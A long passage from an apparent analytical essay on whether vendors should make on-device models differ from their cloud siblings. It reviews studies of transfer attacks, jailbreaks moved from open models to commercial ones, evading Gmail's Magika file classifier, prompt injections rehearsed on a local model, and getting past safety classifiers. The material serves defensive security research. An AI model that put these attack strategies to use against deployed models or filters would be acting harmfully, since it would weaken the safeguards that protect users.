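The same question applies to OpenAI's gpt-oss models and GPT, and to Meta's Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark. In each case, outsiders can download a model from the company whose cloud model they want to attack. But two models from the same developer may not share training data or a teacher, and the Qwen results show that even successive models in one line can have little in common. The vendor has both models and can measure their similarity in an afternoon, while outsiders have to infer it from the models' answers.

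A secret local model matters more when the vendor has published nothing similar, because it is then the closest relative of the cloud model that an outsider could obtain. The attacker's main alternative is to train an imitation of the cloud model through harmless queries. Apple could be in this position, since it says its local and server models share a foundation.

### How close have tests come to a commercial pair?

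*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing attacks on an open model's commercial siblings. The researchers trained a small language model to jailbreak a target over several turns of conversation, then tried it on commercial models. After training against Gemma 3 27B, its success rate was 69 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. After training against gpt-oss, its success rate was 76 per cent on GPT-4.1-mini and 71 per cent on GPT-4o.

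Kinship may have little to do with these high success rates. Attackers trained on a mixture of other vendors' models also transferred strongly. The attacking model used only the open models' answers, not their weights. It also received the commercial model's replies during each conversation and could adjust its next message, so some of its success came from querying the target. Gemma 3 27B is also far too large to run on a phone.

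*JailBound* (2026) reached 36 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro with attacks prepared on a Qwen model. The 34-point difference from the figures above can't be credited to Gemma, because the two papers used different attacks. A fair comparison would keep the method, the requests and the judge the same, and change only the model used to prepare the attacks.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to this in the test described earlier, where the small Gemma 2 added only 1.6 points in attacks on the large one. But they used only readable prompts and open models.

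He and colleagues also suggest that a close relative might still help because models differ in how they react after refusing. Their attacker could often recover from an early refusal by Qwen 2.5 7B, but seldom from one by gpt-oss-20b, so it had to start more cautiously with the latter. An attacker who practises on a model that reacts like the target learns how cautious to be without alerting anyone. How a phone model reacts depends on its safety training, and a vendor may well train its small and large models differently in this respect, so the two could be very similar on harmless prompts and still refuse in different ways.

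Most of the studies also attack models without separate filters, whereas a cloud service may use such filters to check requests and answers. In Lin and colleagues' tests, one such filter cut the success rate of their BERT-based attack on Llama 2 13B Chat from 100 to 11 per cent. When they adapted the attack to the filter, the rate rose to 61 per cent. An attacker can't learn about a filter that exists only on the server from the sibling's weights, so he has to learn about it through queries, as he would without the sibling.

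## Can a vendor make the two models differ, and does the protection last?

A vendor can make its local model much less useful for attacking its cloud model, often with little loss of accuracy. But an attacker who knows about the change can undo much of this protection by training more surrogates. Google's defence for a classifier behind Gmail has held up best so far. It leaves the public model unchanged and puts a secret key in front of the server model.

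### How similarity-unpairing works

Hong and colleagues proposed a defence called similarity-unpairing. The vendor takes a finished model and trains a copy of it a little further, so that the copy's input gradients no longer line up with the cloud model's. This takes about a tenth as long as the original training. It minimizes the following quantity, averaged over the training pictures:

L(f′(x), y) + λ × sim(f, f′, x, y)

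Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, f is the cloud model and f′ is the copy the vendor will ship.

The first term, L, is the ordinary classification error, which keeps the copy accurate. The second term is the penalty, which in the version that worked best is the cosine between the two models' input gradients for the same picture. The number λ sets how much accuracy training may give up for a lower cosine. The cloud model f stays fixed because Hong and colleagues assume that no vendor would accept a worse cloud model to ship a small one.

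The protection depends heavily on λ, and a stronger penalty is not always safer. On CIFAR-10, a λ of 0.1 raised the attacker's average from 29 queries to 135, but he still fooled the cloud model every time. With a λ of 1, he succeeded 15 per cent of the time, and the copy kept its 91 per cent accuracy. With a λ of 10, he succeeded 97 per cent of the time, and the copy's accuracy fell to 72 per cent.

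The formula also favors a cosine of −1, which would give the attacker full information because he could go in the opposite direction. A vendor should aim for 0, which gives him none.

Hong and colleagues tried the same penalty on two other kinds of similarity. Penalizing similar outputs lowered the fooling rate to 80 per cent at best, probably because both models still have to give the right label, which limits how far their outputs can differ. Penalizing similar activations, the numbers inside the network just before its final layer, left the fooling rate at 100 per cent for every value of λ.

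The activation penalty compares the two models' internal numbers position by position, so it is sensitive to their order. If one model represents a picture as (3, 0, 1) and another as (0, 1, 3), the cosine between them is only 0.3, although both contain the same information and the next layer can use it in either order. Hong and colleagues give this as a reason why separately trained models can look less alike than they are. It probably also explains why the penalty failed, since training can lower the measured similarity by rearranging the internal numbers without changing how the model responds to any picture. Input gradients don't have this problem, because each entry belongs to a particular pixel and the pixels are in the same order for both models.

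### Where it helped and where it did not

The 15 per cent result came from a full-size network, which would be too large for many devices. Results for smaller models were more mixed. Each pair of numbers in this table shows the value before and after unpairing.

| Sibling | Average queries | Fooling rate | Sibling's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized, CIFAR-10 | 14 → 1,132 | 100% → 74% | 91% → 91% |
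| Pruned, CIFAR-10 | 20 → 881 | 100% → 81% | 88% → 91% |
| Distilled ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 752 → 2,337 | 85% → 43% | 88% → 84% |
| Distilled NASNet, CIFAR-10 | 1,714 → 1,114 | 62% → 78% | 82% → 88% |
| Quantized, ImageNet | 13 → 240 | 100% → 97% | 76% → 73% |
| Pruned, ImageNet | 12 → 64 | 100% → 98% | 73% → 74% |

The defence worked well for the quantized CIFAR-10 sibling. Attacks using the altered sibling succeed 74 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for an attacker who trains his own model with the cloud model's architecture, so the sibling is now the worse surrogate. It may still be useful, though. Failed attacks, each counted as 4,000 queries, account for most of the average of 1,132 queries. Successful attacks took only about 100 to 150 queries, no more than with the attacker's own model. He could try the sibling first and switch to his own model for the pictures where the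 sibling fails.

On ImageNet, the altered siblings were still excellent surrogates. Attacks using an independently trained model succeeded 87 per cent of the time with an average of 650 queries, while those using the altered quantized sibling succeeded 97 per cent of the time with 240. Hong and colleagues found that the protection grew slowly with longer training. They suggest, but did not show, that more training or larger steps might bring it up to the level on CIFAR-10.

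Unpairing the distilled NASNet helped the attacker. This sibling was a poor surrogate to begith with, because its design is very different from the cloud model's. Unpairing raised its accuracy by 6 points and the fooling rate by 16, probably because the first term in the formula kept training a half-trained student, which made it better at the task and therefore a better surrogate. Applying the objective before, during or after distillation increased NASNet's fooling rate to 79, 86 and 78 per cent respectively, although Hong and colleagues write that it can reduce the danger at any of these stages.

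SqueezeNet, another compact design that was already a poor surrogate, went from 67 to 73 per cent after unpairing. Its accuracy fell slightly, so better training can't explain the rise, though chance might. In general, Hong and colleagues found that the danger drops considerably once the cosine between the two models' gradients falls below about 0.4. A vendor whose models are already below that level has little to gain from unpairing and should check that it doesn't increase the danger.

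The vendor also has to quantize the model before unpairing it. Accuracy fell to 68 per cent when Hong and colleagues unpaired the large CIFAR-10 model before quantizing it, and to 47 per cent when they tried to do both at once. They found it extremely difficult to make the 8-bit version of a model have very different gradients from the 32-bit version while keeping both accurate. Quantizing first avoided the problem.

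### Why the best result is too good

The 15 per cent fooling rate is lower than the 28 per cent that the same attack achieved with no surrogate, because the altered model misled the attacker.

A sensible attacker would notice this after a few pictures and go back to attacking the cloud model directly. His real success rate would then be about 28 per cent, or 82 per cent if he can train a good surrogate himself.

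The simulated attacker followed the altered gradients without checking whether they were useful, and Hong and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the defence. Such an attacker could train the local model further without the penalty, or train it to imitate the cloud model's answers to harmless queries, as Angell and colleagues did with language models. Hong and colleagues leave open whether stronger attacks would defeat unpairing, and whether a vendor would undermine it by releasing several versions of a model over time.

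### The Gmail case

A study of a real product partly answers the first question. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked part of Gmail's malware filter and then tried several defences, including unpairing. Milad Nasr also led the study of 12 language model defences described earlier, but the Gmail study had a different team, mostly from Google.

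Gmail checks attachments in stages. A fast scan looks for known malware. If that scan finds nothing, classifiers identify the file's type, such as PDF or script, and send the file to a scanner for that type. One of these classifiers is Magika, a small neural network that recognized 113 file types at the time. For speed, it reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the PDF scanner may never examine it.

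Google had published Magika as open-source software with the same weights that Gmail was using, so anyone could compute gradients for the production model on their own computer. Magika was not a phone model, but the attacker was in the same position as with Amazon's SageMaker, where the local and server models were functionally identical.

Nasr's team tested 1,130 files, ten of each type. By changing 10 bytes, they made the classifier, Magika, give the wrong type about 90 per cent of the time. Five bytes were enough when the altered file didn't have to work afterwards. When it did, reaching 90 per cent on seven common file types took 13. With Gmail's permission, the researchers sent a malicious file to their own account, and it arrived. They had to get past Gmail's other checks as well, so fooling Magika would not always be enough.

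The researchers then looked for a way to keep Magika public without exposing Gmail.

The simplest defence was to train the same network again from a different random start and keep the new weights secret. When the attacker had only one model from a different start, changing 10 bytes worked 35 per cent of the time instead of 90. But he could train more models and look for changes that fooled all of them. Even one extra model helped noticeably, and with many, his success rate approached what he would get with the production weights. He would need suitable data to train these models. The researchers used 20 million files from GitHub and VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware.

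Giving the secret model a different architecture also helped against an attacker with a single surrogate, but he could again narrow the gap by training several surrogates, this time with varied architectures.

Next, the team changed which parts of a file the secret model reads. This hindered the attacker more, but one who trained up to 4,096 surrogates, each reading slightly different parts, could still succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. An attacker who first used queries to narrow down which parts the production model reads needed fewer surrogates.

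For adversarial training, the researchers added altered files with their correct labels to the secret model's training data, so that it learned to resist small changes. The model withstood changes up to the size used in training, but larger ones succeeded almost every time. Accuracy on normal files fell from 99 to 97 per cent when the training covered changes of 10 bytes, and to below 90 per cent when it covered 15.

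Finally, Nasr and colleagues tried similarity-unpairing, altering the public model so that its gradients differed from the secret one's. This barely affected accuracy and made attacks prepared on the public model less effective. But their attacker, who knew about the defence, applied the same training objective to the public model to produce several altered versions, then prepared attacks that fooled them all. This greatly reduced the number of bytes the attacker had to change to succeed 90 per cent of the time. They conclude that a resourceful attacker can probably get around unpairing.

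This test used one small classifier, and the attacker needed data and computing power. Unpairing may still stop somewho only downloads the public model and does nothing more. But a vendor should not treat the fooling rates Hong and colleagues report as an estimate of what a determined attacker would achieve.

### Why several surrogates are better than one

A simplified calculation explains why training more models keeps working. Suppose each model's gradient has a shared part, which reflects the task and the training data, and an individual part, which comes from the model's own random start. In a space with many dimensions, the individual parts of different models are nearly perpendicular to each other.

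Let the shared part have length 1 and each individual part have length r. If the attacker averages the gradients of N surrogates, the shared part stays the same, while the individual parts mostly cancel out and shrink to r/√N. The cosine between his average and the target's gradient is then:

cos = 1 / (√(1 + r²/N) × √(1 + r²))

For example, if r is 2, one surrogate gives a cosine of 0.20, four give 0.32 and sixteen give 0.40. The attacker can't get above 0.45 however many surrogates he trains, because the rest of the target's gradient comes from its own random start, which he never sees. An attacker with the target's weights gets a cosine of 1.

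Retraining therefore hides only the individual part, and the attacker can recover the shared part by training his own models. The calculation is also consistent with Katzir and Elovici's finding that two networks with different random starts often fail on different pictures. A single surrogate can be unreliable even when a group of surrogates is reliable.

The cost of this approach depends on the model's size. Magika is small enough that a well-funded attacker can train hundreds of copies. Hardly anyone could afford to train even a few large language models from scratch, but many could fine-tune several copies of an open one.

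### A secret key on the server

To hide the shared part as well, the vendor must make its production model process inputs differently from the attacker's models. The defence Google deployed does this by scrambling each file's bytes before they reach the classifier.

The scrambling uses a shortened form of AES, the standard encryption method. AES uses a secret key to substitute, rearrange and mix 16 bytes at a time. It normally repeats this for at least ten rounds, after which the result looks random, but Gmail's version uses one round. With a given key, the same 16 bytes always come out the same way, so a classifier trained on scrambled files can still learn the patterns that distinguish a PDF from a script. Its accuracy dropped considerably with more rounds.

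An attacker may know all of this and still not know the key. If he trains a surrogate with a different key, the surrogate receives a different input for the same file, so its gradient is a poor guide to the production model's. He could guess which parts of a file the classifier reads by training a few thousand variants, but an AES key has at least 2^128 possible values, far too many to try.

Nasr and colleagues tested the defence by simulating an attacker who trained 512 surrogates with different keys and random starts, then looked for changes that fooled all of them. Even with 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20 per cent of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. The team worked with Google's engineers to put the defence into Gmail before publishing the attack.

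Nasr and colleagues claim that having the public version now gives an attacker no advantage, which would make its marginal attack value zero. Their test supports this for the kind of transfer attacks they tried. Some of the remaining 20 per cent may not come from the surrogates, since changing enough bytes at random also sometimes causes misclassifications.

The defence does less against the attacker's other options. He can still send files to Gmail and learn from the results, and according to the paper, a large enough query attack could get past the defence. Anyone who stole the key and the production weights could attack the production model directly. The number of changed bytes is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because malware authors can often change thousands of bytes when they need to.

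It is also unclear how well the method would work on other tasks. Nasr and colleagues suspect that it succeeded because file types differ so much that a classifier can tell them apart even after scrambling. Models for photographs and text may depend on subtler patterns that the scrambling would destroy. The vendor also has to retrain its production model on scrambled inputs, which breaks Hong and colleagues' rule that the cloud model must not change. Retraining is acceptable for a small file classifier but would be very expensive for a large language model.

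### When attackers keep the old versions

Vendors update their local models regularly, and an attacker can keep every version. He could then use the saved versions as the extra surrogates he needs instead of training his own.

*Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar problem, in which a company's server model leaks repeatedly. After each leak, the company replaces the model with a new version trained on the same data. The attacker keeps all the leaked versions and uses them together to attack the current one. The company tries to keep the success rate of these combined attacks as low as possible for each new version.

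A Chrome user who saves every copy of Gemini Nano is in much the same position as this attacker, except that Google releases the versions on purpose. This makes the vendor's task easier, because a vendor always knows which models it has shipped, while Ding and colleagues have to assume that the company notices each leak.

They argue that a new random start or a different order of training data is not enough, because models trained on the same data tend to learn the same things. The Gmail results mostly support this. A new random start protected against an attacker with one surrogate, but much less against an attacker with many. Other researchers have trained groups of models to differ from each other, but they must decide in advance how many models they will want, and the computation required rises quickly. In one group of five, attacks still transferred from one model to another 79 per cent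 of the time.

Ding and colleagues make versions of a model differ by adding some unrelated synthetic data to each category in the training set. For a photo album, one version of the classifier might learn from cat pictures plus an abstract pattern also labelled "cat", while the next version gets a different pattern. Both learn to recognize cats, but each also picks up irrelevant features of its own. Attacks often exploit features like these, so an attack that works on one version is less likely to work on the next.

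Choosing the patterns carefully works better than choosing them at random. Ding and colleagues prove for a simplified case that careful choice makes combined attacks much less effective, and their method searches for patterns that will make the next version resist attacks from all the earlier versions. On three image tasks with between 7 and 1,283 categories, they report that it protected the new versions significantly better than existing methods, including one that picks the added data at random.

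The idea suits a vendor with small classifiers, which could ship one version to phones and keep another on its server. But the vendor has to train every version from scratch. The attacker in this scenario also relies on leaked models, whereas the one in the Gmail study trained hundreds of his own using the vendor's method. To stop an attacker like that, the vendor would have to keep its choice of patterns secret and choose from too many possibilities for him to imitate.

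### Divergence in language models

Two recent studies test methods that use fewer resources to make a vendor's private language model differ from a model that attackers hold.

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) trains a small adapter that changes a model's internal representations of harmful requests so that they no longer resemble those of another model, the anchor. The training uses only 30 harmful requests and no jailbreaks, and takes 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

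Like the penalty that failed for Hong and colleagues, this one works on internal states. Each model has a table of how similar its internal states are for every pair of requests, and the penalty is essentially the cosine between the two models' tables after centring. Unlike with the earlier penalty, rearranging the internal numbers doesn't help, because it leaves the table unchanged, so training has to change which requests have similar internal states. Further terms in the training objective steer harmful requests towards refusal and keep the answers to harmless ones close to the original.

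Wertheizer and colleagues first tested whether similarity by this measure correlates with successful transfer. The rank correlation was 0.91 within model families and −0.34 between them. These results support the idea that sibling models are useful surrogates more than they support a general link between similarity and transfer, though they come from only about a dozen models in three families.

They then tried 2,000 jailbreaks, prepared with the GCG gradient attack on 20 source models, on five defended models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The success rate was at most 1.1 per cent on each model, and the largest drop was on Mistral 7B, from 36 per cent. The side effects were modest overall. On the main test of harmless requests that sound harmful, the defended models refused at most 6 percentage points more often, but on a second test, one model refused 13 points more often.

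Making the models differ may not be what stopped the attacks. When the researchers removed the penalty on similarity and kept the other terms, none of the transferred jailbreaks succeeded on Mistral, but the model refused far too many harmless requests, 32 points more than before. So the terms that encourage refusal were enough to block the attacks in this test, and the similarity penalty mainly made the resulting model usable. Wertheizer and colleagues describe the penalty as a form of containment, though elsewhere they call it the core security mechanism.

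Anchors from other model families protected better than those from the same family, so the phone model a vendor would naturally use may not be the best anchor. The method also did worse against attackers who had the defended model's weights. It lowered their success in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model, but one attack, which alters the numbers that represent the input text, still succeeded 40 to 88 per cent of the time on the two largest models. An attacker on a cloud service wouldn't have those weights, so a more realistic test, following the Gmail study, would give him several copies of an open model that he had defended in the same way.

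Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, consider a company that builds its private model by fine-tuning a public one. The attacker has the public base model but can't query the private model. For the four base models also used to test defences, prompts prepared on the base succeeded against the private models an average of 67 to 89 per cent of the time. Attacks usually worked best when prepared on the private model's actual base, though those prepared on unrelated models often succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Existing defences helped only moderately. Circuit breakers, for example, left the success rate between 52 and 67 per cent.

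Their own defence again uses a secret key. Before fine-tuning, the company shuffles the units in some of the base model's layers and rescales numbers in others, so that the changes cancel out and the model gives exactly the same answers. It then fine-tunes this disguised copy. The attack's success rate fell to between 18 and 31 per cent.

The effect is surprisingly large. When first disguised, the copy answers every prompt just as the public model does, so every jailbreak that works on one works on the other. All the protection therefore has to arise during fine-tuning. Shuffling units should make no difference to fine-tuning, because ordinary training treats all units alike, so the rescaling would have to account for the whole drop. Other researchers should reproduce the result before a vendor relies on it. Tan and colleagues also concede that someone with access to the protected model could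 work out an approximate key.

The key in Gmail changes the production model's input every time someone uses it, so a surrogate with the wrong key always works from the wrong input, whereas Tan and colleagues' key changes only where fine-tuning begins. An attacker could disguise and fine-tune several copies of the public model with his own keys, then look for prompts that work on all of them. If the private model still shares its main weaknesses with those copies, he wouldn't need to know its key.

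## Should vendors make the two models differ?

Vendors should make the two models differ if the local model is a compressed copy of a cloud model that attackers have a reason to fool. The case for doing this is much weaker if the vendor distilled the local model or trained it separately, and the effort would usually do more good elsewhere.

The argument for deliberate divergence has four premises:

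1. Attacks prepared on the sibling work better on the cloud model than attacks prepared with the alternatives.
2. The difference matters to real attackers.
3. Divergence removes the difference.
4. Divergence costs the vendor less than the harm it prevents.

All four have to hold, and how well they hold depends on how the vendor made the local model.

### Do siblings produce better attacks?

An on-device model helps an attacker if it is a compressed copy of the cloud model. With a quantized copy, an attacker needed an average of 14 queries per picture, compared with 864 when using a model he had trained himself. Hong and colleagues also tested attackers who can't query the cloud model while preparing their pictures. They prepared pictures on each surrogate (the model the attacker has), sent them to the cloud model once, and compared the drop in its accuracy with the drop caused by pictures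 prepared on the cloud model itself. A score of 1 means that the surrogate was as useful as the cloud model's own weights.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pruned copy | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Attacker's own model, same architecture as the cloud model | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Distilled ResNet18 | 0.70 | – |
| Distilled NASNet | 0.40 | – |
| Separately trained MobileNetV2 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
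| Separately trained NASNet | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Separately trained SqueezeNet | 0.45 | 0.28 |

The quantized copy got the highest possible score. The pruned copy may have matched it on ImageNet, since another table in the same paper gives it 1.00. On CIFAR-10, the best distilled sibling beat the attacker's own model by 0.04 and the best separately trained sibling beat it by 0.06, but both differences are within the spread between runs. The rest of the siblings did worse.

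Giving the on-device model a different shape does not protect the cloud model much if the two still share weights. Hong and colleagues cut smaller networks out of a "once-for-all" model, and attackers who used them as surrogates fooled the full model 98 to 100 per cent of the time, with 22 to 122 queries on average. Attackers who used an unrelated small network succeeded 67 per cent of the time and needed about 1,400 queries.

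The first premise therefore seems to fail for separately trained sibling models. But the attacker in these tests had the vendor's training pictures, so the scores are little reassurance for a vendor with an unusual private dataset.

For distilled language models, the first premise is plausible but unproven. Angell and colleagues found that attacks transfer well between all highly similar models, but an attacker can also create some of that similarity by asking the cloud model harmless questions.

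### Would attackers use the advantage?

In the Gmail study, Nasr and colleagues concede that there are very few known cases of real attackers using gradients to harm a production system. They consider malware an exception. Disguising a malicious file from a specialized scanner takes a lot of skilled work, much more than changing 13 bytes so that the file never reaches that scanner.

Hong and colleagues describe another case where the advantage would matter. A company might use one classifier for sexual images both to screen uploads to its storage service and to flag videos on its public site. If it ships a small version to phones to save bandwidth and keep pictures private, an attacker can use that version to prepare a video that might get past both services.

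With language models, the advantage depends on how freely the attacker can practise on the cloud model. Apple's *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute*, a guide for app developers, lists unlimited use of the local model but a daily limit on requests to the server model. Users can raise that limit by paying for more iCloud storage. Developers can switch an app between the models by changing one line of code, without modifying the app's instructions or tools.

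That is convenient for developers, and also for someone planning a prompt injection. An attacker who can work out an app's instructions can test injections against them on his own phone without using up his limit, then plant the finished text where a victim's app will send it to the server. This testing is useful only if the two models react alike. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes all of Apple's current models as distilled from Gemini models, which is a broader claim than Apple's own statements support. If it is right, the local models share a teacher even with AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which Apple uses for tasks where the model operates tools, the same tasks that prompt injection targets.

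### Does divergence remove the advantage?

Divergence only has to make the sibling no more useful than what the attacker already has.

Ordinary fine-tuning does not make the two models differ enough to stop an attacker. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a cloud model for 200 passes through the training data, as many as the original training took. The attacker then needed an average of 70 queries instead of 20, but succeeded just as often.

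Similarity-unpairing did better, particularly against attackers with a single attempt. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the quantized copy's score from 1.00 to 0.31 and the distilled ResNet18's from 0.70 to 0.37, both well below the 0.66 that the attacker's own model scored. In the same test, it lowered the separately trained MobileNetV2's score from 0.76 to 0.35, with a one-point loss of accuracy. But on ImageNet the quantized copy still scored 0.91, and the scores of the siblings that were already poor surrogates barely changed.

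Unlike these attackers, those in the Gmail study knew about the defence. They got around it starting from the vendor's own weights, so the published model still saved them work.

A more thorough solution, for vendors that want the accuracy of a compressed copy, is to train a second large model from a different random start, ideally on different data, and compress that one for the phone. Hong and colleagues mention this option and dismiss it as too much work. It is too much work for a large language model, but for a spam filter or a file checker it may take a few days of computing. The phone's model should then be about as useful to an attacker as a model he trained himself, provided he could get similar data.

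None of these changes helps once the local model is on people's phones, because the vendor can't recall the files. Hong and colleagues advise treating any server model as insecure if a related compressed model has been published. The vendor then has to change the cloud model, as Google did for Gmail.

### What does divergence cost?

Separate training can reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, the three compact networks reached 71, 71 and 50 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the quantized copy. Some of that gap comes from the compact networks' size, and MobileNetV2 lost no accuracy on CIFAR-10.

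The vendor also has to do most things twice. Hong and colleagues list two training setups, two datasets and two sets of bugs to fix, and language models would also need two rounds of safety training. Suppose testers find that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines when people ask in verse. A vendor that distils its phone model from its cloud model can correct the cloud model and distil again, which may carry much of the correction over to the phone model. With two unrelated models, it has to correct and test each one. But a vendor like Apple, whose main local and server models already have different architectures, is probably doing some of this extra work anyway.

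Users notice differences between the models when a product switches between them. Apple tells developers to retry a request on the local model if the network is down. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, describes a local model that passes a task to the server if it judges that it can't handle the task itself. It says the switch from Gemini Nano to the cloud happens at about 3,000 words of input. An app might summarize a letter about a relative's overdose when the user is at home, but refuse on a plane with no connection. To prevent this, the developer has to test each feature on both models.

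Switching between the models also lets an attacker choose which one to target. He can turn off his network to get the local model, or pad his request to get the cloud model. The more the models' flaws differ, the more options this gives him, at least for tasks the local model can do.

Making the models differ need not change their ordinary answers much, because unpairing targets how a model responds to tiny changes in its input. The unpaired quantized copy kept its 91 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. But two models that each get 9 per cent of pictures wrong could still disagree on as many as 18 per cent.

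### Is this security through obscurity?

Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A vendor that protects its cloud model by hiding how it differs from the local one seems to break this rule, since the protection may fail once someone learns the difference.

Nasr and colleagues answer that a lot of ordinary software depends on small secrets. They cite encryption keys, address space layout randomization, which loads parts of a program at unpredictable memory addresses, and stack canaries, which are secret values that reveal when someone has overwritten adjacent memory. An attacker who knows the method still doesn't know the value, there are too many possible values to guess, and the defender can replace one that leaks.

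Google's defence for Gmail fits this description. Nasr's team published the code, while the key, the production weights and the training data remain private. The defence doesn't depend on hiding the data, since the attackers in the team's tests trained on similar files. Google could replace a leaked key, but this would take longer than changing a password because it would have to retrain the classifier on newly scrambled files.

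The reply doesn't work for the other methods. The attackers in the Gmail study never had to guess the production model's random start, even though it has countless possible values, as a key does, because models from other random starts shared enough of its weaknesses. An attacker could guess a hidden architecture, because there are only so many sensible designs to try. A vendor can check whether its own secret works like a key by giving its testers everything except the secret and seeing whether their attacks still fail.

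### Does a readable model help defenders?

Magika is also a good argument for leaving local models readable. Its developers said they had not designed it to resist attack, and invited outsiders to send examples that fooled it. Nasr's team did, and Gmail had a new defence before the paper came out. The flaw might have lasted longer if Google had kept the weights secret.

However, most of the team worked at Google and Magika's developers supplied the test files, so this was hardly an outside audit. An independent researcher would have had little more than the weights, which would also have been available to criminals with no reason to report what they found.

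The audit also revealed a flaw in Gmail only because the public and production models were identical. The more effectively a vendor makes its models differ, the less researchers can learn about the cloud model from a flaw in the local one, so the vendor can't get the full benefit of both divergence and outside audits. A vendor that makes its models differ should give outside researchers supervised access to the cloud model.

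### Could the vendor spend the effort better?

Vendors could instead encrypt or disguise the local weights. Huang and colleagues report that disguising a model's weights with a tool called DynaMO lowered the share attackers could extract to 53 per cent, from 99 per cent, and increased memory use by 28 per cent. TZ-LLM, which runs a language model in an isolated part of the phone's hardware, increased the wait before an answer starts by 5 to 28 per cent. Encrypting only the stored file gives weaker protection, because the phone has to decrypt the weights to use them, and several tools can then copy them from memory. Another attack, ArrowMatch, recovers disguised weights by comparing them with the public model they came from, which is a problem for any phone model built on an open one.

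Even perfect encryption of the local model would not stop an attacker from querying it. If it is a quantized copy of the cloud model, he can run a query attack on it and send only the finished adversarial image to the cloud, so closer monitoring of cloud queries would not catch him either.

Strengthening the cloud model works against every surrogate, including other vendors' open models, whereas making the vendor's own two models differ doesn't help against those. When Hong and colleagues trained the cloud model on altered pictures, attackers with a quantized or pruned copy succeeded 53 to 64 per cent of the time instead of 100 per cent, and needed well over 1,000 queries on average. With most other siblings, they succeeded about 25 per cent of the time. But the training also lowered the cloud model's accuracy by 10 to 20 per cent, which few vendors would accept.

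For language models, putting separate classifiers around the cloud model seems more worthwhile than making the two models differ. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its predecessor classified requests and answers separately, and testers got past it with answers that looked harmless unless one had also read the request. The new system classifies the two together. A first check runs on every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a second check that uses more compute. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to Claude's internal states as it writes.

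Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a method that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, while the original classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.38 per cent. It used about a fortieth of the computation of the first classifier that judged requests and answers together.

These are the developer's own results, and they cover only questions about weapons. Nobody in the bounty programme for an intermediate version found a method that worked fully on all eight questions either, but experts outside the programme broke that version with automated tools and a lot of effort. The final version may have similar flaws that nobody has found.

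A vendor that ships such a classifier to phones loses much of this protection. Testers of the intermediate version found five serious jailbreaks in 569,000 queries, or about one per 114,000. If an attacker sends that many queries to the vendor's servers, the vendor has a long record of them. With a copy of the classifier on his laptop, he can do most of the searching without the vendor seeing it, and can also compute gradients.

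The first check uses little compute, so it is the part most likely to fit on a phone, but it is also the worst part to give away. In the intermediate version, the more compute-intensive second check ran only on the roughly 10 per cent of traffic that the first check escalated. An attacker who learns to get past the first check therefore gets past both. The local model still needs its own filter, since phones rely on it when they are offline, but the vendor should train that filter separately from the cloud's first check. This is also deliberate divergence, and it is affordable because the filter is small.

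A linear probe is harder to expose through an on-device model, because it needs the cloud model's internal states. If the on-device model's internal states were similar enough, an attacker might be able to train an imitation probe on them and test attacks against it. This is speculation, but vendors that use probes should measure the similarity before they ship the on-device model.

### When is divergence worth its cost?

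In the table below, query control is loose if an attacker can make thousands of attempts and see the results, and tight if the vendor stops the attacker after about a hundred. "One attempt" covers silent filters and prompt injection. Unless otherwise noted, the verdicts are for an attacker who can get training data similar to the vendor's. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from related tests.

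| Local model | Query control | Is divergence worth it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Loose | Yes, if attackers have a reason to fool the cloud model | Hong and colleagues: 100% success, against 82% with the attacker's own model |
| Compressed copy | Tight | Yes; the case is strongest here | Hong and colleagues: 14 queries on average, against 864 |
| Compressed copy | One attempt | Yes | Hong and colleagues: the quantized copy scored 1.00, against 0.66 to 0.74 |
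| Distilled sibling | Loose | No | Hong and colleagues: 85% success, against 82%. Angell and colleagues: attackers can imitate a language model through harmless questions |
| Distilled sibling | Tight | Probably not* | Hong and colleagues: their averages imply about 180 queries per success, against 175 |
| Distilled sibling | One attempt | No for classifiers. For language models, only if the method is cheap and holds up against attackers who know it* | Hong and colleagues: scores of 0.40 to 0.70, against 0.66. Hofer and colleagues: injections worked better within the Qwen family, but the targets also differed in strength |
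| Separately trained | Loose | No | Hong and colleagues: 67 to 87% success on CIFAR-10, against 82% |
| Separately trained | Tight | No* | Hong and colleagues: 656 to 1,508 queries on average on CIFAR-10, against 864 |
| Separately trained | One attempt | Only if the vendor's training data are private and unusual* | Hong and colleagues: scores of 0.28 to 0.72, against 0.66 to 0.74, but the attacker had the vendor's data |
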